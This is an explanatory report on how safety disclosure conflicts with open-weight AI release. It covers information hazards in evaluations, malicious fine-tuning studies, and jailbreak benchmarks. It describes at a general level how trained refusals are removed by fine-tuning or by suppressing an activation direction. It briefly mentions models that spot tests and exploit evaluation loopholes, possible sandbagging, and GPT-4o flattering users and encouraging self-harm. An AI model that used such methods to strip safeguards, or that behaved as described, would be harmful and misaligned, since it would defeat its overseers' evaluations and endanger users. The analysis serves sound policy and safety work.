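# Where safety disclosure and open-weight release conflict

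## What is being asked for, and where do the two demands collide?

The developer of an open-weight AI model has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download a copy, run it and change it. Safety disclosure is what a developer tells the public, a regulator or chosen experts about a model's dangers, tests, safeguards and incidents. People who want transparent AI tend to ask for both. The two demands usually support each other, but sometimes meeting one makes the other harder or more dangerous to meet.

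### What a download makes possible

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts these numbers bit by bit until its predictions are good. For the leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone who has a copy has most of what the developer paid for.

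A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and people can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer can log, filter and cut off that use. Some services offer only a chat window or an app, others let customers' software send requests directly, and a few let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them a copy of the weights, which they would have with an open-weight release.

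A fully open-source release includes the training data and code as well as the weights, under a licence that puts few limits on use. An open-weight release need only include the weights, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Bengio and colleagues count Meta's Llama models as open-weight only, because they come with restrictive licences and without the training code.

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

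*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what someone can do with a downloaded model that a user of a hosted one cannot. Hosted services commonly use separate programs to screen prompts and replies for signs of harm. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but the downloader can leave them off. Trained refusals (the model's learned habit of declining harmful requests) are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. That can take only a small number of harmful examples, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. And a person running a model on a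 private machine leaves no record on the developer's servers, so the developer cannot notice a suspicious pattern and close the account.

Most of the benefits of open weights come from the same freedoms. A hospital can keep patient records on its own premises. A small team can adapt a model to a language that no large company has supported, and a researcher can study the model's inner workings, which are not visible through a chat window.

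Hosted and open-weight models differ less sharply than they first seem to. Users trick hosted models into misbehaving too, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers of hosted models sell. Retraining the largest open-weight models also takes serious computing power and skill. But this barrier offers limited protection, because one capable team can strip a model's refusals and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

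### Why a release cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. That August it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for such files. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch.

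Hosting platforms can delete a file, which deters many casual wrongdoers but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, describes this as the lack of an "undo button".

A developer can delay publishing its weights but cannot take them back once they are published, so it needs to understand the model's dangers before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. But people who defend computer systems learn by working with capable models, and waiting to release the weights can delay that learning.

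### What developers disclose, and to whom

Safety disclosure is needed because a file of weights doesn't show what the model can do. Somebody has to run the model, test it and write down what happened.

Test results are the most familiar kind of safety disclosure. The most important here are from dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure how much a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers usually publish some of these results in the model card or system card that accompanies a release. Testing an open-weight model only as released is not enough, because others will modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement of any worst-case assessment.

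A risk assessment goes beyond test scores to a judgment about danger. A model may do well on a test of hacking skill and still add little danger if equally good hacking models are already free to download. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible, and a good assessment includes both an estimate of that risk and the reasoning behind it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

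Developers can also describe their safeguards: what they filtered out of the training data, how they trained the model to refuse, and what monitoring runs alongside it. For models that reason at length before answering, Tse and colleagues want model cards to state whether the safety monitor reads all of that reasoning or only the final reply. Incident reports are filed after release to notify an authority that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm.

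All of this can go to different readers. The public gets the model card. A regulator may get more. Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Vetted experts may get the most, including access to the model before its release. One finding can therefore exist in several versions, and much of the argument over disclosure is about who should get which one. The public might read that a model "did not provide significant help" with a chemical weapon, the regulator might see the scores and the method, and a handful of chemists might see the questions and the answers.

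### Why the two demands are often allies

The openness side made its case most fully at the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy people. The convening grew out of a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,800 signatories declared that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the convening's proceedings (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), argues that openness can improve safety because it allows independent scrutiny, lets many parties build their own protections instead of waiting for one company, and lets people from more cultures and language groups help decide what counts as harm.

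Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Some standard measures of how well a system detects harmful content require the probabilities behind its answers, and François and colleagues observe that certain hosted services do not provide them. An outsider with the weights can compute them. An outsider can also repeat a developer's published test to see whether they get the same result, or try attacks that the developer never thought of.

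Some of what the field knows about safeguards comes from research on open weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, credits this research with showing how shallow trained refusals are. Researchers found that they could remove refusals by suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity. The finding improved understanding of safeguards, but it is also a method for removing refusals.

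François and colleagues borrow another argument from computer security, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA has described a general consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get the tools anyway. The precedent has some value as an analogy, but a published hacking tool does not usually come with the general ability to plan, explain and write new tools. The proceedings also came from working groups that included staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, all with a stake in open models, and François and colleagues argue for the benefit without measuring it. They acknowledge gaps, including a shortage of safety tests in languages other than English and weak defences for AI agents against hidden malicious instructions.

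Safety disclosure also supports open release, because published tests help people judge a model before they build on it. When Thinking Machines released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it described how it had assessed them. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests to see what they could then do. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The post gives few numbers, but readers who doubt the conclusion can download the models and test them. The assessment and the weights are each more useful when both are public. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders could test those models but had no way to learn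 what Meta itself had checked.

Bengio and colleagues are more guarded than the convening about how far the alliance holds. They accept that more testers make it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a flaw. They think the benefits of open weights may outweigh the risks for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, but they leave the question open for more capable models.

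The same division appeared in public in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 technology companies urged the government to avoid broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, whose hosted models compete with open-weight ones, also opposed a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejected the companies' claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The disagreement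 was about capable models, where disclosure and release begin to conflict, and hardly anyone in this exchange opposed open weights as such.

### Three points of conflict

A detailed account of a dangerous capability is more hazardous when every reader can download the model. Such an account is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Suppose a developer discovers that its model, after a little extra training, can guide a beginner through a laboratory step that usually defeats beginners trying to grow a dangerous virus. If the model is hosted, the developer can publish the finding and block such questions the same day. If the weights are public, an attacker can learn from the finding which model to download and how to train it, and the developer can't block the questions. The developer may therefore disclose less, or it may treat the finding as a reason to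 withhold the weights, as Z.AI did for a time with GLM-5.3 while security partners examined the model. Either way, it limits disclosure or open release, and a developer that badly wants to release has some reason not to look too closely for such capabilities.

Developers also leave things out of what they publish, to protect trade secrets or security, and disclosure laws allow this. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from its training data so that the model never learns the dangerous parts. Outsiders can judge whether the filter was thorough only if they know what it removed, but an attacker could use the same list to decide what to put back by fine-tuning. Redacting the list makes this harder, but honest users must then take the safeguard on trust, in a model that the developer has presented as open to inspection. Redaction may not stop the attacker either, because a determined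 person with the weights can probe the model for gaps without the list.

Incident reporting depends on somebody seeing the incident and knowing which model was involved. Someone might download a model, train away its refusals, rename it and upload it. A second person might then use this derivative (a model made by modifying another's weights) to run a fraud from a home computer. The original developer would have no logs and might never hear of the fraud. The person who made the derivative might be anonymous, and the victim probably wouldn't know that a model was involved. A law can require the developer to report serious incidents, but the developer can report only those it learns about. Bengio et al. and Tse et al. both leave open who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends.

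## Can publishing a dangerous-capability evaluation help someone do harm?

A published evaluation can help someone do harm. Some parts are far more useful to an attacker than others, and several of those are more dangerous when the model's weights are public.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard". In *Information Hazards* (2011), he applied it to the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Several of the kinds he distinguished apply to AI evaluations. A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. A skilled person can supply the details, and learning that something is possible may prompt a rival to attempt it. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, which saves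 effort for a person who would otherwise have to search through many options for a good way to do harm.

Published evaluations mostly create attention hazards. The biology is often already in textbooks and journals, and the evaluation adds the fact that a particular model is good at explaining it.

Bostrom thought that the best response to dangerous information is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh the harms. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He added that limits on information have often served special interests, which is a reason to examine closely what AI developers and government testers choose to withhold.

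### What an attacker gains from each part

A developer can separately publish or withhold five parts of an evaluation: the headline score, which steps toward harm the model helps with, the test tasks, the method used to elicit the capability, and the model's outputs.

The headline score is usually the safest part of an evaluation to publish. Someone who reads that a model answers 60% of hard virology questions correctly learns that it may be worth trying. If the model is hosted, they still have to get past the developer's filters, and the developer can close their account. If the weights are public, they also learn which model to download, but they could often have guessed. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model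 at its release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The same assessment records that Z.AI had advertised the model as the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks, so an attacker looking for a model to write malicious software would have learned little from CAISI's ranking.

A report of which steps the model helps with is more useful to an attacker. Making a biological weapon involves several tasks, including planning, obtaining materials and laboratory work. If a developer reports that its model is good at diagnosing failed experiments but poor at planning a whole project, an attacker could use that to decide which tasks to give to the model and which to give to a person. The developer of a hosted model can tighten its filters around the relevant step before publishing, so the report may be out of date by the time an attacker reads it. A report on a model with public weights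 stays accurate as long as anyone keeps a copy of those weights.

Test tasks can contain dangerous facts. A correct answer to a question about a pathogen helps even a reader who has no AI model, so this risk is the same whether the tested model is hosted or downloadable. The risk of publishing questions without answers depends more on the model. A hosted model will probably refuse to answer the most dangerous ones, but someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and then ask. A downloader who has both the questions and the answers could also train the model on them, or run the test after each round of fine-tuning to see whether the model was becoming more dangerous.

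Public weights make the most difference when an evaluation's method is published. Testers rarely get a model's best performance just by asking, so they write elaborate prompts, connect the model to search engines and other software, or fine-tune it. A developer that trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before release, to learn how bad misuse could get, ends up with something close to a recipe for making the model dangerous. If the model is hosted, a published prompt works until the developer blocks it. A fine-tuning recipe is of little use unless the developer sells a fine-tuning service, in which case it can screen the training examples. Both the prompt and the recipe keep working on downloaded weights.

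If a model wrote a working protocol for something harmful during an evaluation, anyone who reads the transcript has the protocol, even if the model itself is only available through a hosted service. There is still a good case for showing transcripts to outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that full transcripts help them verify a developer's results and notice incorrect methods, and it suggests redacting sensitive information that is not core to the results. Redaction protects hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a reader with the weights can rerun the prompts and fill in the gaps, unless the developer has removed the prompts too.

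### A worked example

An invented example shows how much hosting can matter. Suppose that 1,000 people with bad intentions follow AI research, and that a certain method makes a model give dangerous help. Publication raises the number of them who learn the method from 20 (2%) to 100 (10%), and each person who learns it tries it once. The developer's safeguards block 95% of attempts if the model is hosted, but nothing blocks them if the weights are public.

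For the hosted model, publication raises the number of successes from 1 to 5, so it adds 4. For the open-weight model, it raises the number from 20 to 100, so it adds 80. In general:

added successes = readers × (share who know the method after publication − share who would know it anyway) × share of attempts that get through

A success here means only that the model gives the help. Most of these people would still fail to build a weapon.

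The gap between the hosted and open-weight models shrinks if others would soon find the method anyway. Suppose hobbyists posting on forums would have raised the share of people who know it to 8% within a few months. Publication then adds only 20 people, who produce 1 extra success with the hosted model or 20 with the open-weight one. The open-weight figure is still 20 times higher because hosting blocks 95% of attempts, but the difference has fallen from 76 successes to 19. If the share would have reached 10% without publication, publishing only makes the harm happen sooner.

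It is hard to know how soon others would find a method, but AI may be shortening the time. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological AI tools themselves. An attacker with a capable agent might now need only a hint instead of full instructions.

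The assumption that hosting blocks 95% of attempts may also be too optimistic. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. If hosting blocked only half of all attempts, publication would add 40 successes for the hosted model, compared with 80 for the open-weight one. A technique that testers develop on a hosted model may also work on other models, including the open-weight ones that people will download next year, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

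The example leaves out the benefits of publication. A warning that led suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully might prevent more harm than those 80 successes would cause. But suppliers could act on such a warning without knowing the method.

### What evaluators withhold

Many evaluators try to publish the warning but withhold the details. Some benchmark designers reduce the problem by leaving out the most dangerous questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The July 2026 version has 279 questions. This exclusion makes the test somewhat less relevant, because it measures practical virology knowledge, and a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through every step of making a weapon. The Beam team also ran the Human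 Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. A test that matches the threat more closely gives better evidence of danger, but its questions are presumably harder to publish safely.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to write questions that anyone could safely download. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is close to it or forms one component of it. The team dropped questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two other experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team took legal advice on whether publication would comply with US export controls.

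Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions but kept them as a private test. Two open-weight models scored similarly on the public and private biology questions, before and after the team applied a technique for erasing dangerous knowledge. This suggests that a test that is safe to publish can replace one that is not, and that little is lost by withholding the most sensitive questions. But the two models were small and are now old, and the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones, which makes the similar scores less surprising. Li and colleagues also criticise keeping whole benchmarks private, which they think holds back research into reducing misuse.

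The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. This guidance sorts information about evaluations into what developers should tell the public, what they should share with trusted experts and what they should keep private. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations that asks developers to make more of the details public.

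| Layer | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Public, unless it confirms a specific new threat or weakness | Public, with a measure of uncertainty and a point of comparison |
| Steps the model helps with | Research question public; full threat description for trusted experts | Type of attacker, route to harm and capability of concern public |
| Test tasks | A harmless or redacted example public; private question sets stay private | Number of questions and one example public, redacted if necessary |
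| Method | Details for trusted experts | Public, in sufficient detail |
| Model outputs | Private if they show how to exploit a specific model | One sample answer public, redacted if necessary |

The two differ most over disclosing the method, which is also where public weights matter most. Readers need to know something about the method because a low score means little if the testers barely tried. Many of the experts behind the Forum's guidance wanted developers to publish their methods, but the group did not reach consensus. It suggested that developers could instead publish the number of hours they spent or their general approach, such as giving the model tools. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit sensitive details if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in the public report.

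McCaslin and colleagues think good reporting is especially important for open-weight models, but the Forum does not set separate tiers for them. The Forum's guidance is deliberately precautionary and draws on expert discussions. It cites no case in which a published evaluation helped an attacker.

Some of the Forum's experts argued that developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to be able to check the claim. Developers often make this claim to justify releasing weights. It seems right that they should show more evidence, but a detailed explanation of why the model failed could still show an attacker what to add by fine-tuning.

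UK AISI, a government tester, combines results from many models, avoids comparing named ones and withholds the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". In one of its studies, people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who used only the internet. Publishing results this way warns the public without showing an attacker which model to use or what to ask it, but regulators and customers can't tell which developers should be doing better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also reports combined results without operational detail, and argues that hiding the evidence would itself do harm by slowing the development of safeguards.

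CAISI names GLM-5.2 and reports that it answered a private set of sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it was compared with. Learning that the model's refusals are weak gives a determined attacker little help because, as CAISI notes, anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove them. The Forum still advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models. A published gap in safeguards is more useful to an attacker when the model is hosted, at least until the developer closes it. Describing what a model can do is more dangerous when its weights are public, because attackers can remove the refusals that would limit their use of those capabilities.

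Evaluators may keep a test secret to stop developers from manipulating the results, whether or not the questions would help a criminal. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains that the institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score looked safer.

### Could developers disclose the danger and then patch it?

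Computer security specialists have dealt with dangerous information for decades, and many of them think that secrecy offers poor protection. Attackers find flaws on their own, and users cannot defend against a flaw they don't know about. Researchers who find a flaw therefore often tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a patch and then publish. The Frontier Model Forum gives similar guidance for AI, which is to keep a specific weakness in a model private until the developer has patched it or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed.

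This can work for a hosted model, but it works badly for open weights, mainly because the person who would have to install the patch may be the attacker. People who run a web browser want its security updates because the flaws put them at risk. Someone who gets dangerous help from a downloaded model has good reason to keep the old copy.

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, withheld the details of even known attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The techniques came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but only authorised auditors and trusted researchers may examine the exact prompts, templates and code. Since the techniques were already in circulation, withholding these materials mostly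 keeps attackers from getting a convenient, working collection. It also makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

In cybersecurity, the software that a model might attack can still be patched. One of CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Each flaw has a patch, so a model that learns to exploit them poses little threat to an up-to-date browser. CAISI could name the model, the benchmark and the score without revealing how to break into anyone's computer. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available goals, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a hosted model from Anthropic.

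Biology has no repair as quick as a software update. Vaccines and treatments protect against particular diseases, but they take much longer to develop and distribute. Controls on materials are a closer equivalent. Li and colleagues suggest screening all orders for synthetic DNA so that people cannot easily buy a pathogen's genetic material.

Suppose testers found that a model could help a customer disguise a dangerous DNA order. They could tell the DNA suppliers, wait for them to improve their checks and then publish, as a security researcher would. They would probably have to wait longer than the researcher, because many companies would have to act, and any that didn't would leave a gap. But if the testers found that the model could coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work, no supplier could fix the problem, and waiting 12 months to publish would not remove the danger.

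A delay might still help in that case if the method became common knowledge in the meantime, because publication would then add little. Testers of open-weight models would therefore do better to tie publication to events, such as improved screening or independent discovery of the method, than to a fixed date.

The security specialists are still right that secrecy is fragile, and public weights make it more fragile because anyone can search the model for the same weakness. Publishing nothing also keeps DNA suppliers and health agencies from preparing. The headline finding and a general account of the steps involved are the less hazardous parts to publish. They are usually enough for these groups to prepare, and those who need more can get it privately.

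The best time to repair an open-weight model is before release. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks filtering dangerous material out of the training data among the most important safeguards. In the institute's research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than 10 times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. In a later study, from October 2026, UK AISI tried filtering on open-weight protein models and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. The time between testing and release is thus the nearest thing to a patch window for open weights, and it helps only if testing reveals the danger.

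## What can a pre-release test prove about a model that anyone may modify?

A pre-release test can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe to publish. Even if testers fail to get dangerous help from it, people who download the weights can make other attempts, which may succeed.

### Why the shipped model's score is a minimum

An open-weight model's score as released can understate what a modified copy can do. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on Gryphon Free Response, a biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to be better at biology scored higher than the experts.

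The zero is almost no guide to the danger of gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can modify an open-weight model. It would be informative for a hosted model, which most users would have to take as they found it. A test of the model as shipped gives only a lower bound on what it can do. Refusals hide some of its ability, testers with clumsy prompts or too few tools miss more, and further training may add skills it lacked. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even careful testers may see less of a model's ability than a later user does.

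A developer can also get a misleadingly reassuring result by testing a model through its own service, if that service screens prompts and replies. Such a test measures the model and the filters together, but a downloader can run the model alone. A fair test of open weights leaves the filters off and includes versions that the testers have deliberately trained to be harmful.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on biological, chemical and cyber tasks, with and without their safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the gap between the two versions widened as the models grew. These models are now old, but the pattern suggests that tests of the shipped version miss more as models become more capable.

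Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning gives a higher and more useful lower bound on what it can be made to do, but not an upper bound. Casper and colleagues list several other ways of altering a model, most of which researchers have studied much less than fine-tuning, and trying every variation would cost too much. The weights also remain available after the test, so someone may combine them in two years with tools that the testers did not have. A worst-case test can show, at most, roughly what an attacker with similar skill, money and tools could achieve today.

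### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, and published a worst-case fine-tuning test of the larger model. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The OpenAI researchers then took the role of this attacker, using the company's best training techniques. They made a version of the model that almost never refused requests and checked that it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained the model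 on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions for the study, one of which was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level of danger that OpenAI calls High. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The researchers compared the model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what a determined person might get out of the hosted model by trickery.

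The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what people could already do in biology with open-weight models. To answer it, they compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert score | Result of the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 80% | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
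| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3 and the experts; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3; too close to the three open-weight models to separate |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in protocols that are not online | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3; clearly above the open-weight models |

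SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also gave feedback on the study. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group made the formal judgment that the model did not reach High in either field.

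The cyber training achieved little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. These problems had little to do with hacking, and a small amount of specialised training could not fix them. The biology gains came mostly from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped in the cyber tests, where the original model never refused.

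OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It kept the fine-tuned versions private and described the training only in general terms, so outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly, although they can run a similar one on the same weights. Wallace and colleagues accepted that even a general description could help an attacker, but thought the benefits of openness outweighed that risk.

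The study used small training sets and simple tools, and the researchers did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-prepared attacker might get further. But the researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added.

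The biology result also leaves less room for error than "below High" suggests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, presumably before the hostile training, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on the tacit-knowledge test, and that the best models scored within five points of the experts. In July 2025, the month before the release, OpenAI had decided to treat its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

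### What Thinking Machines added

Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026 covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study but reported far fewer results. The company tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. It also tested their responses to harmful requests and to harmless requests that resembled them, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

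Four outside organisations each tested Inkling in a different area. FAR.AI looked for dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for the model, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. Thinking Machines says that none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open-weight models, and that where they compared safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker.

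Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, but mentions no extra training in biology or hacking. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models on the dangerous tasks. This is decent evidence about an attacker who only wants to remove the refusals, but it is weaker evidence if the attacker also wants to teach the model new skills.

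Thinking Machines says it is "important but not sufficient" that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use. This is a sensible addition, since a model that runs on a desktop computer is more dangerous than one with the same biology score that needs a data centre. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own study left out such factors, because it used test scores alone to estimate what gpt-oss added. Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

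### Dangerous compared with what?

Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply the term to intentional misuse. They compare the risk from open models with the risk from closed models and from existing technologies such as web search. An analyst using their framework first identifies a specific threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

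This approach does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk to automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders already had good tools. But they found that open image models added considerable risk of sexual images of real people being made without consent, because users could tailor the models to particular victims and run them on a phone.

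They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, some of whom worked at SecureBio. Gopal and colleagues gave 17 people two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the original and one with its safeguards removed, and asked them to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants had to pretend to have bad intentions and make them obvious. The researchers meant the original model's frequent refusals to represent those of a future model with near-perfect safeguards.

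The original Llama 2 almost always refused the openly malicious requests, while the modified version nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the modified version much more helpful. Nobody gathered everything needed to obtain the virus within one to three hours, but one person came very close. Modifying the model cost about $200, compared with millions of dollars to train Llama 2. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards were at release.

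The experiment showed that the model's refusals had blocked help and could be cheaply removed, but not that the help mattered. Participants could search the web throughout, and no group had the internet alone, so nobody could tell how far they would have got without a model. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that information about dangerous pathogens was already online, and cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to it. They added that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily flawed.

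The criticism was right about the experiment, which had no internet-only group for comparison. The UK AISI study described earlier included one and tested better models, and the novices with leading models did much better than those with only the internet. Gopal and colleagues had explicitly been arguing about future models, and later evidence favors their view on the narrow point of whether a model can add to a web search.

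In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* recorded a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. That consensus does not settle what a model should be compared with. If a hosted model has the same abilities but its safeguards stop most misuse, an open-weight equivalent still adds risk. OpenAI's comparison with a non-refusing o3 partly hides this added risk, because ordinary attackers could not get that version and would have had to trick the public one. Hosted models' safeguards do fail, however, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these models are safe.

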